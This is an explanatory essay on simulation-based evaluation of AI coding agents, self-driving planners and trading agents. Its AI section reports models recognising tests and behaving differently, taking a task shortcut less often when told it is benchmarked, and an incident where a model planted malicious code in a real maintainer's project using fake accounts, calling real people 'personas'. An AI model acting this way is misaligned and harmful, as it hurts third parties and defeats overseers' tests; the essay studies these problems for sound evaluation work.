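Replay is much harder when an agent acts through tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and call network services hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects its next step. If the new model issues a command that is not in the log, there is no recorded result to show it. Letting an unreleased model run that command on the live systems would risk the damage that the test is supposed to forecast.

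Williams and colleagues have a second language model make up the result. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also played the part of the tools. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets the recorded result and a similar one gets a plausible variation, including failures such as a dropped connection
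- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can actually run any command that needs no network or other outside state
- a searchable database of past commands and their results from other conversations
- network services that it can read but not change

To test realism, the team showed another GPT-5.4-based model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. This discriminator chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The team had improved the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts in turn over eight rounds, so the test got harder as the simulator improved. But both were built on the same model and may miss the same flaws.

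The discriminator test measures how realistic a simulation looks, not how accurately it responds to what the agent does. Suppose the agent tries to delete a folder that a colleague is using. "Done" and "permission denied" are both ordinary results, so the test would not detect that the simulator had returned the wrong one. But the colleague loses her work only if the deletion succeeds.

The simulator's reliability therefore depends on where its answer comes from. When it runs the command in the container, the result is correct for that copy of the code, even if it looks odd. When it varies a recorded result, the new result is a guess, and the researchers note that the original run helps less as the new model takes a different path. When the agent would change something outside the container, by sending a message or publishing a package, read-only access can show the state beforehand but not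 how people would respond, so the simulator has to make up any angry reply from a colleague.

In a more direct check, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own earlier work and compared the rates of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, the replayed rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the discriminator's confusion because the forecast is about rates of misbehaviour. But it is also an easy case, as with a car that repeats its logged path. A model repeating its own tasks is likely to issue many of the same commands, so the log can supply many of the results.

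### Does the model know that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can spoil a measurement even if every simulated person and tool responds perfectly, because the model may act differently than it would in real use.

Deployment simulation is very good at producing conversations that a model takes for real use. The researchers gave transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For the traditional evaluations, which ranged from coding problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Signs of a test included exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that looked like tests, people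 were trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

Besides measuring whether a model can recognise a test when asked, the researchers counted how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its own reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of runs in a set of scheming tests.

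In all of these simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 continued chats it had begun itself. A candidate model would find another model's replies in the history, and a more perceptive one might notice the change of style. Newer models do pay more attention to such cues. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models, including a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, that model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would recognize a regenerated chat as a test, because the model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the institute's tests were purpose-built.

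Evaluation awareness does not always change a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

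When a test uses simulated people, what the model notices about the test can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model recognising that the people are simulated and recognising that someone is checking its conduct. In the first case, the model may treat the simulated people worse than it would treat real ones, since nobody gets hurt, so the test overstates the harm. In the second, it may behave better than usual, so the test understates the harm. Both can happen in the same run, and nobody knows how to correct for the combination.

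The investigation followed a real incident in July 2026, when an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project while working on a security exercise for the institute. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, but the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas" and treated them as part of the test.

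The institute then rebuilt the situation with simulated tools and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. As the evidence grew, the model increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still kept attacking in every observed run when left to continue its task. So its belief that people were simulated was not a simple mistake that better information would correct. The researchers think it was closer to an excuse for finishing the task.

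In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the attempt in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators against dismissing its attacks as harmless play, because in the incident, a model used the same reasoning about a real person.

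Regenerating a single reply largely avoids this problem, because a real person wrote every user message the model sees. Extending the simulation to include the user's reaction would add messages that no person wrote, which would give the model new clues that the conversation is a test.

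## How well do simulated road users react to a vehicle that departs from the log?

A driving test must continue past the first move, unlike the conversation replay, because a merge takes several seconds and nearby drivers respond throughout. Whether the simulated drivers follow a formula or learned from recordings affects how much the tested car appears to disturb others, and sometimes which self-driving system ranks best.

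### Drivers built from a formula

The standard rule-based driver is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. Its formula is:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ her preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The gap she wants, s*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance she covers in T seconds, and an extra margin when she is closing in. The constants a and b are her normal acceleration and comfortable braking.

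Take the gentler merge described earlier, with the driver at 20 m/s and a car that appears 30 m ahead, closing at 5 m/s. Reasonable settings are v₀ = 25 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². The gap she wants is then 2 + 30 + 28.9 = 60.9 m, about twice what she has, and

acceleration = 1.5 × [1 − 0.41 − 4.12] ≈ −5.3 m/s²

That is very hard braking, though slowing at 0.45 m/s² would have prevented a crash. In the 15 m merge, the formula gives about −40 m/s², which no car can achieve, so a simulator has to cap it. The formula works well for ordinary following, where gaps change gradually. After a merge, it calls for enough braking to restore a comfortable gap immediately, while a person would usually accept a short gap for a few seconds.

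It also ignores the merging car until that car is in her lane. With a clear road ahead, the same settings make her accelerate at 0.9 m/s² while the car beside her is already moving towards her lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes both errors in nuPlan's rule-based traffic, which ignores attempts to change lanes and then brakes too hard. These drivers also can't swerve. Programmers can add rules for changing lanes or giving way, but each manoeuvre needs its own rule.

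Researchers disagree about whether these simulated drivers yield too much or too little. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call them overly accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* criticizes them for not cooperating at junctions. Both descriptions fit the formula that controls the drivers, which makes them yield heavily to a car in front and not at all to one approaching from the side. A test that uses this formula can therefore exaggerate the agent's effect on another driver after merging in front of her and miss its effect on her before the merge.

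### Drivers trained on recordings

Learned drivers take account of vehicles on all sides. SMART, the model that won Waymo's simulation challenge in 2024, works much like a language model. It divides movement into half-second pieces and matches each to one of 1,024 standard movements, which serve as its vocabulary. A neural network then predicts each vehicle's next movement from the map and the traffic's recent movements. In the version that Hagedorn's team built for nuPlan, the software updates the scene every half second and picks the most probable movement for each vehicle. Always picking the most probable movement makes the simulation repeatable, but real drivers don't always react the same way to the same situation.

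Diffusion models start with random paths and remove the noise in steps until the paths resemble those that vehicles take in such a scene. The model in *nuPlan-R* gives every vehicle its own noise level at every moment. The software can then insert the tested car's latest movements as fixed while every vehicle's future path is still undetermined.

*nuPlan-R* applies this model only to the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, to save computing time and keep the traffic from becoming unrealistic. It ranks vehicles by distance, relative speed and difference in heading, and those not selected replay the log. This is sensible for testing whether the car gets through a junction, but it is a poor way to measure congestion because a wave of braking cannot travel back through a queue of replayed vehicles.

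Both kinds of model learn by imitation. In training, the model receives a few moments of recorded traffic and is penalized more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened next. A driver who has held 20 m/s for the past second will almost certainly hold it for the next half second, so a model that ignores the car beside her will be right in nearly every example. Examples that would correct the model are rare because people usually merge when there is room, and Montali and colleagues note that Waymo's recordings contain few close calls.

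Errors also build up over a simulated drive because each prediction starts from the model's own earlier output, whereas in training it normally starts from a true history. SMART is therefore trained on histories with small random errors added, and a later model, CATK, is SMART trained further on its own simulated drives. This training helps the simulated vehicles recover from their own mistakes, but it cannot teach them how a real driver would have responded if the car ahead had done something else, because no log contains that response.

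### Scoring simulators by their likeness to the log

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge has done much to define what counts as a good traffic simulator. For each recorded scene, an entrant submits 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers compare these with the log on nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. For each measurement they build a histogram from the simulated values and look up the probability p that it gives to the logged value. If half of the simulated speeds for a car lie between 19 and 20 m/s, a logged speed of 19.5 gets a probability of 0.5. The score for a measurement is

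m = exp(average of log p over the drive)

and the overall score is a weighted average of the nine, in which collisions and leaving the road count double. An exact copy of the log scored 0.722 in 2023, and the best entry scored 0.645. The copy falls short of 1 partly because the histograms do not require events to happen at the right time. That leniency allows for natural variation, but in a tight merge, braking a second late can mean a crash.

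The score separates crude driver models from better ones. Hagedorn and colleagues list 0.62 for the Intelligent Driver Model and 0.76 for SMART on the 2024 version. But it only measures how well a simulator predicts what people did after the move the recorded car actually made.

The entrant's simulator also drives the self-driving car. The rules require separate decisions for the car and the traffic at each step, but one model can make both, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it can then coordinate everyone's movements to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues recognized the problem themselves and suggested testing simulators with self-driving systems that the entrant does not control. They also warned that an entry that discards simulated futures containing collisions could make the car look safer than it is.

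### Separating the car from the traffic

ReactSim-Bench makes this separation by fixing the car's new path in advance. The car mainly changes its speed or timing in 937 of the 2,636 scenarios, shifts sideways (for instance, into another lane) in 900, and heads in a different direction in 799.

A collision counts only if the other vehicle is at fault, which usually means its front hits the car. Most of these crashes don't count in nuPlan's own scoring, but here they show whether the driver behind failed to react.

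The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for replay and six learned simulators. SMART, CATK and TrajTok make predictions using a vocabulary of movements, CTG and VBD use diffusion, and MTR is an older model for predicting paths. The near-miss figures include vehicles that hit the car or came within half a second of hitting it.

| Simulator | At-fault collisions per scenario | Near misses per scenario | Collisions when the simulator also drives the car | Average distance from the log (m) | Steps with impossible acceleration |
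|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | 1.54 | – | – | 0.2% |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.078 | 2.55 | 0.6% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.082 | 1.16 | 0.01% |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.40 | 0.0125 | 0.802 | 9.7% |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.40 | 0.0095 | 0.799 | 10.3% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.42 | 0.0099 | 0.827 | 3.2% |

All six models react to some extent. SMART avoids about 86% of the at-fault collisions that replay produces, but 14 remain in every 100 scenarios, even though the researchers chose conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid. A developer who tests a car in this traffic will therefore still see some false crashes.

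SMART's collision rate is eleven times as high when it does not control the car. The simulator's loss of control explains only part of this increase, because the car also takes a more awkward path. Separating the two causes would require having SMART drive the car into equally awkward situations, which the benchmark does not do. Still, the rate of 0.0125 measured when SMART controls the car is a poor guide to how often its simulated drivers will hit a car that someone else controls.

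Simulated road users that stay closer to the log do not necessarily react better to a vehicle that departs from it. CATK is slightly closer to the log than SMART but no better at reacting. Its collision figure is 0.143 against SMART's 0.142, a difference too small to call it worse. The contrast is larger between CTG and MTR. CTG's vehicles stay closer to the log than MTR's but have four times as many at-fault collisions with the independently driven car. In one scene, that car leaves a ramp earlier than it did in the recording. Under CTG, a simulated vehicle on the main road barely departs from its logged path and hits the car. Under CATK, the vehicle slows too little and also hits the car, while under TrajTok it brakes in time.

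Realism is still a partial guide to how well a simulator reacts. The three simulators closest to the log also have the fewest at-fault collisions. A very unrealistic simulator is unlikely to react well, but among the realistic ones, closeness to the log doesn't show which reacts better.

For measuring effects on others, the last column worries me less as a ranking than as a warning about braking data.

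SMART's vehicles accelerate or brake at more than 6 m/s², the benchmark's limit for a real car, in almost 10% of time steps. Some of this may be jerkiness from joining standard movements together, and some may be impossibly hard braking that prevents a collision. Either way, an evaluator could not measure the agent's effect on the driver behind directly from the simulated motion.

The benchmark also has no penalty for overreacting. A simulated driver who stops abruptly whenever a car comes near would avoid hitting it, and would lose points only if others then ran into her or her braking was physically impossible. Montali and colleagues rejected collision rates as a measure of realism for a similar reason, since vehicles can avoid collisions by never moving. A low collision count therefore shows that simulated drivers avoided other vehicles, but they may have slowed down far more than people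 would.

### How often the simulated driver updates

A learned simulator can plan several steps at once and carry them out before it observes the scene again. In the 15 m merge, where the gap closes at 8 m/s, a simulated driver that updates every half second loses up to 4 m before it can respond. If it updates every two seconds, it can lose up to 16 m, which is more than the whole gap, so it may hit the car before its next update.

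Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally improved reactions, though not for every model, because each update also adds a little error. In the Waymo challenge, that error can outweigh the benefit of frequent updates. Montali and colleagues ran the same prediction model at two rates, and it scored 0.575 with two updates a second but only 0.338 with ten. An entry called MTR+++, which updated once every two seconds, scored 0.608, behind only two versions of the winning system. Developers who tune a simulator for that score may produce simulated drivers that respond too late.

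The interval also acts as a kind of reaction time, although developers choose it based on accuracy and the computation required. In the 15 m merge, a delay of half a second led to firm braking and a delay of 1.5 seconds led to a crash. Changing the interval could therefore change the measured effect on the driver behind, even if the agent stays the same.

### Changing the drivers changes the ranking

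*nuPlan-R* shows that changing only the simulated drivers can reverse the ranking of two self-driving systems. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that proposes several paths along the lane, simulates them and picks the best. Diffusion-Planner learned to drive by imitating people. On nuPlan's hard test set, PDM-Closed scores 75.19 and Diffusion-Planner 68.83 among rule-based drivers, but among learned drivers PDM-Closed scores 67.33 and Diffusion-Planner 75.70. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed stays ahead in both kinds of traffic.

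The paper concludes that rule-based planners had benefited from simple traffic and that learned traffic gives a fairer test. It supports this by scoring the paths that human drivers took in the recordings. On the random set, these paths score 94.25 in learned traffic and 75.86 in rule-based traffic.

However, replay gives the human's paths almost the same score, 94.03, so a simulator that never reacted would pass this check. The score of 94.25 shows that the learned drivers fit well around a car that follows the log, but not how well they react to one that departs from it.

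Hagedorn and colleagues ran a similar experiment with SMART in place of the diffusion model and did not find the reversal. Each cell in the table gives the hard-set score among rule-based drivers first, then the score among learned drivers.

| Driver of the tested car | Diffusion traffic, *nuPlan-R* | SMART traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 → 67.33 | 76 → 74 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 → 75.70 | 68 → 63 |
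| PlanTF, another imitation planner | 60.34 → 73.41 | 59 → 58 |
| Logged human path | 68.80 → 85.85 | 69 → 64 |

The two teams' scores among rule-based drivers agree to within about a point, so other differences in set-up probably matter little. The disagreement comes from the learned drivers. Both models were trained on nuPlan's recordings and look more realistic than the rule-based drivers, but one raises Diffusion-Planner's score by 7 points and the other lowers it by 5.

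One likely reason is that traffic in *nuPlan-R* stays closer to the log, since only selected vehicles react and the rest replay. This would help planners that imitate people. *CaRL* reports that such planners do reasonably well in replayed traffic, which resembles their training data, but have trouble adapting to rule-based traffic. Diffusion-Planner also learned from the same recordings as the simulated drivers around it, so they may share habits, including bad ones. *nuPlan-R* used Diffusion-Planner to drive the car when it checked how realistic its traffic was.

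SMART is not known to be more accurate than the formula. The logged human scores lower with SMART, which may mean that its simulated drivers depart from the log even when they have no reason to. The ranking of PDM-Closed and Diffusion-Planner depends on the simulator, and neither team has a record of what the real drivers would have done had the car behaved differently. Replacing the formula with a learned model therefore does not settle which ranking is correct.

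A planner can also come to rely on the drivers it trained with. The planner from *CaRL* trained in rule-based traffic. In Hagedorn's lane-change tests in dense traffic, it scored 66 among rule-based drivers but 29 among SMART's drivers. In light traffic, it scored slightly higher with SMART's drivers, 69 compared with 63. Each density had only ten scenes, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the 37-point drop in dense traffic suggests that the planner relied on other drivers to make room.

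### When the movement is right and the picture is wrong

The experiments above give the planner exact positions. *RECAST* tested a planner that steers from camera images, and measured how much the flawed vehicle images described earlier change the result. It took nine recorded scenes, removed all moving traffic except one vehicle, and had that vehicle cut in, approach head-on or stand facing the planner's car. It ran the same planner 54 times with each way of drawing the vehicle, and kept the vehicle's movements the same across them.

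The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs with vehicles reconstructed from the original recording, and in 34 of 54 with complete vehicles generated from a single image, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). Two other methods of generating complete vehicles did almost as well against the same background, with 33 and 30 collision-free runs, so most of the gain seems to come from showing the planner a complete vehicle.

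The test covered a simple case, a single vehicle on an otherwise empty road, and did not measure effects on anyone else. The same fault could distort a measurement of those effects. If a planner brakes because it mistakes a smear for an obstacle, even a perfectly responsive driver behind it will brake too, and the evaluator will record a burden that the car would not have caused on a real road.

### Counting the burden on other drivers

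Even when the simulated driver behind the car can brake, nuPlan's score doesn't include how hard that driver brakes. Adding reactive traffic therefore makes the test harder for the car without measuring the car's effect on other traffic.

A few driving studies measure how a car affects the drivers behind it. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) counts how often an aggressive driver behind a turning car has to brake abruptly. Its controller reduced these events by 20% to 27% in simulation, depending on the amount of oncoming traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) times how long an automated car waits to move after the vehicle ahead sets off. It treats 0.8 to 2 seconds as normal and more than 3.5 seconds as ultra-conservative. This measures the car's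 own behaviour, but a slow start at a green light also delays everyone queuing behind it.

The broadest attempt comes from Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Flow*, who score the whole traffic system on simulated roads modelled on six American cities. For each trip, they add up the time lost:

delay = ∫ (1 − α) dt

where α is the vehicle's speed as a fraction of the free-flowing speed, with a maximum of 1. Twenty seconds at half speed therefore adds ten seconds of delay. Vehicles that cannot enter the road because of a queue accumulate delay too, so a car that blocks a junction cannot hide the people stuck outside the map. Another measure counts hard braking by any vehicle, defined as slowing at more than 3 m/s² for at least 0.3 seconds. The remaining measures cover completed trips, collisions, close following, uneven speeds, energy use and how far a sudden slowdown grows as it passes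 from car to car.

Dong and colleagues ran each system twice, once driving every vehicle and once driving about 30% of them among rule-based traffic. A controller based on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 71.8 out of 100, and the simulator's built-in traffic controller scored 64.6. Three learned systems that steer from sensor data scored lower, with LEAD at 54.2, UniAD at 49.2 and Alpamayo at 37.5. LEAD does very well on a popular benchmark that scores only the car itself, but in *Ego2Flow* it scored 0.45 out of 1 for hard braking, against 0.60 for the built-in controller, and 0.15 for passing slowdowns along, the lowest of the five.

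These results are good evidence that a car can score well on measures of its own driving and still make traffic worse in simulation. They are weaker evidence that learned systems are worse for other people than rule-based ones, because the rule-based controllers received exact positions from the simulator while the learned systems had to work from sensor data. The surrounding traffic also followed rules, which may have favored cars that drive in a similar way.

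The published scores also combine the tested cars with everyone else, so a timid car loses points for its own delay as well as for the delay it causes. Since every system faces the same trips and routes, an evaluator could isolate the effect on others by comparing delay and braking among only the 70% of vehicles that the tested system does not drive, as different systems drive the other 30%.

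## Can a market simulator show how a trading agent moves prices?

In a financial market, prices already reflect much of an agent's effect on other people, whereas a driving simulator shows a car's effect on others only if evaluators add measures such as delay and hard braking. If an agent's purchases push up a share price, people who buy soon afterwards pay more and people who sell receive more. Measuring this effect is hard because evaluators have to work out what the price would have been without the agent.

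### One large order, worked through

For each share, an exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives this example of a book, with prices in dollars.

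| Shares wanted | Buyers' price (bid) | Sellers' price (ask) | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 585.33 | 585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | 585.32 | 585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | 585.10 | 586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | 585.05 | 586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | 585.01 | 586.95 | 50 |

The mid price is halfway between the best bid and the best ask, here 585.635. Suppose an agent sends a market order for 700 shares. It buys everything at the three lowest asks and 100 shares at the fourth, for an average price of

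(200 × 585.94 + 200 × 585.98 + 200 × 586.10 + 100 × 586.89) / 700 ≈ 586.13

The best ask is now 586.89, so the mid price has risen by 47.5 cents to 586.11. An order for 500 shares would have raised the mid price by only 8 cents, because it would have stopped before the wide gap between the third and fourth asks.

A moment later, another buyer wants 200 shares. She would have paid $585.94 a share, but now she pays $586.89, which is $190 more in total. That $190 is the agent's effect on her if nobody else has acted in between.

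Other traders usually react to a large purchase. Sellers may add new offers near the old price, or cancel their offers and ask for more because they suspect the buyer knows something they don't. Market impact, the price with the order minus the price without it, includes these reactions.

The mechanical part of an order's price impact comes from the offers the order uses up, and anyone with a copy of the order book can calculate its immediate size. The behavioural part comes from other traders revising their orders. It matters most for large investors, who usually split a big purchase (a "metaorder") into many small "child orders" over minutes or hours. The pauses between child orders give other traders time to respond.

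### Replay against a hundred simple traders

Balch and colleagues made an early direct comparison between replay and reactive simulation. For the replay, they fed an hour of recorded orders (86,615 events) into a simulated exchange that could also accept an agent's orders. In each run, the agent sent a single market order for twice the number of shares available at the best price. The team did 100 runs with a purchase and 100 with a sale.

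The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, faster after sales than after purchases. This replay captures the mechanical part of impact, because the agent's order removes offers from the book. But the traders who placed the later orders chose their prices in a market where the jump never happened, so their orders gradually rebuild the book around the old price.

The reactive version replaced the recording with 100 simple simulated traders. Each arrived at random times, received a noisy estimate of the share's true value, and chose at random whether to buy or sell. The agent then bought or sold everything on offer within 1% of the best price, and this time the price settled at a new level.

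The researchers offer three reasons. The order left fewer orders in the book, although this matters only briefly because traders cancel their old orders each time they visit the market. The traders also held different numbers of shares afterward, and in this model the more shares a trader holds, the less they value another. Finally, some traders accept the current price when it is close enough to the one they want, so a changed price alters what they do next.

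Balch and colleagues note that a lasting effect fits existing theories of impact better than the price returning fully does. But the lasting effect partly follows from how they programmed the traders' valuations, and the two experiments used orders of different sizes in very different markets. The comparison shows that the choice of environment can determine whether an effect on later traders looks temporary or permanent. It doesn't show which result is right for a real share, and the researchers don't claim it does.

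### Two runs with the same random numbers

To measure impact among the simulated traders, the team ran each simulation twice with the same random seed, the number that determines every random choice in a run. The agent was present in both runs but sent its order in only one. Each simulated trader received the same sequence of random numbers both times, so any difference between the price paths must have resulted from the order.

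Pairing also makes the estimate less noisy. If A is the price at some moment with the order and B is the price without it, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the prices in runs with and without the agent each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose the price has a standard deviation of 10 cents across seeds. The difference then has a standard deviation of 14.1 cents if the two runs are independent, but 4.5 cents if they share a seed and their prices have a correlation of 0.9. To estimate the average impact with a standard error of 1 cent, an evaluator needs 200 independent pairs or 20 pairs with shared seeds.

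Independent runs would eventually give the same average, but a single pair of them would not show how much of the difference came from the order and how much from luck. The advantage also shrinks over simulated time, because each changed trade can alter later ones, making the two runs less alike.

If the agent's order changes how many random numbers the simulation uses, every later draw shifts, even when the runs with and without it share a seed. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing a set of candidate events in advance. Each candidate has a random time and height, and becomes an actual order only if its height is below the current rate of such orders. If the agent's order raises the rate of sell orders from two to three a second, candidates with heights below 2 become sell orders in both runs, and those between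 2 and 3 do so only in the run with the agent's order.

### When replay overstates impact

Replay can also make an agent look more disruptive than it is. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) compared replay with LOBGAN, a neural network that generates the next order from a summary of recent trading. The trading agent bought at regular intervals for five minutes, during which it accounted for about 70% of all trading.

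While the agent was buying, the price rose further in the replay than in LOBGAN. In a real market, professional traders called market makers replace the offers that a large buyer has taken, because they profit from offering to trade. LOBGAN had learned some of this behaviour from its data. The replay contained only the offers from a day without the large buyer, so the agent used them up faster than they arrived. Once the agent stopped buying, the recorded orders quickly pulled the price in the replay back to its old path, while in LOBGAN about two thirds of the peak impact remained.

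The replay therefore overstated the cost to people who traded during the purchase and understated it for those who traded later. This conclusion assumes that LOBGAN's response is closer to the truth. The evidence for that is the response's shape, which resembles what researchers have measured for large orders in real markets.

LOBGAN had its own serious fault, in that limit orders waiting in the book moved its price more than market orders did. The researchers traced this partly to the model relying too heavily on the balance between buy and sell orders at the best prices. An agent trained in such a market could learn to move the price with waiting orders, a strategy that might lose money on a real exchange.

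### What large orders do in real markets

To judge a simulated response, researchers compare it with regularities in real trading. The best known is the square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × (Q/V)^0.5

Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the share's daily volatility, and Y is a constant, usually about 0.5. If a share typically moves 2% in a day, buying 1% of the day's volume raises its price by about 0.1%. Buying four times as much only doubles the impact.

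The second regularity is that impact decays after the last child order. Earlier measurements summarised in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) show it falling to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the purchase, and to about half by ten times that length. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identify the traders, finds a similar pattern in single child orders, whose impact grows with the square root of their size and then fades with the inverse square root of time.

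An agent-based model can help explain the square-root law because researchers can remove one kind of trader and run it again. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated markets for 2,000 stocks. In each market, institutions split large orders, market makers usually refilled the book after a trade, and small investors traded at random. The average exponent was 0.54, compared with 0.489 in Tokyo data. In a smaller set of 20 stocks, the exponent fell from 0.55 to 0.32 when institutions stopped splitting their orders, and to 0.39 without the market makers. Adding trend-following traders or limits on price moves barely changed the exponent.

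This supports the explanation that refilling the order book between child orders keeps impact from growing in proportion to size. The result holds within one model, and other mechanisms could produce the same exponent in a real market. It also suggests that a simulator may get the law wrong because its traders don't refill the book.

### Testing the newer simulators

A reactive simulator needs some memory of recent trades to reproduce price impact realistically. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*, Bodor and Carlier (2025) trained a neural network on German government bond futures to predict how often each type of order arrives. They then added a large purchase to the simulation, split into ten smaller orders. When the network's only input was the number of orders waiting at each price, impact grew in a straight line. The curve became more realistic when they added the recent balance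 between buying and selling as an input.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes a basic simulator in which the price stayed at its peak after a metaorder ended, because the simulated traders responded only to the current book. The team then added a running total of recent purchases minus sales, which fades over time. After a burst of buying, this total makes sales more likely, so the price falls part of the way back.

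They chose the strength of this feedback to make the average path match a theoretical curve, so the good match does not test the simulator. Their trading experiments are more informative. When a strategy's own trades had no influence on the simulated traders, its profit kept growing as it took larger positions. With that influence included, profit levelled off or fell. A test that leaves out this influence therefore overstates the agent's profit, and it also hides what the agent costs the people who trade after it.

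Nigmatulin and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, using five neural networks that generate order-book messages one at a time, as a language model generates words. The networks had trained on four years of data for eight stocks, with no specific training on market impact. The team inserted metaorders, each made up of 100 child orders, into simulated trading in five stocks. The child orders were of ordinary size, and together they made up 10% of market orders during the purchase.

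Every test was run with both buying and selling, because the simulated prices drifted even without added orders. Taking half the difference between the two results cancels any drift that is the same in both.

To separate the mechanical part of impact from the network's learned reaction, the researchers repeated each test with the agent's orders left out of the network's input. The orders still traded in the simulated book, but the network generated later messages as if they had never happened, so these runs show the mechanical part alone. In all 25 combinations of network and share, peak impact was at least three times as large when the input included the orders, which means that most of the impact in these simulators is a learned reaction.

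The reaction is far from realistic, as the results for shares in the chipmaker AMD show. The first column of numbers gives a score from *LOB-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, for how far the generated data are from real data. The last column gives the impact that remained long after a shorter metaorder, relative to the impact when trading stopped.

| Network | Distance from real data | Exponent | Y | Remaining impact |
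|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 |

Y is four to seventeen times too large, so a developer who relied on these networks would greatly overestimate what an agent costs other traders. Impact also grows too steeply with the amount traded. With Mamba3-4k's exponent, buying four times as much multiplies the impact by 3.6 instead of 2. In four of the five networks, the price kept moving in the agent's direction after the agent stopped trading. In GDN, the price fell back a little, but it drifts so much even without the agent that the fall may not be a recovery from the agent's trades.

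Across all five shares, exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and no network showed credible decay. Y was worst, between 12 and 50, for the one share not in the training data. An evaluator should be especially careful about using such a simulator for a market it wasn't trained on.

Mamba3 generates the data closest to real AMD data, but its exponent is further from 0.5 than either S5 network's. The relationship between realism and accurate impact differs for other shares, and for Alphabet it is reversed. As with the simulated drivers, how closely a simulator's output resembles the log does not reliably indicate how well the simulator reacts.

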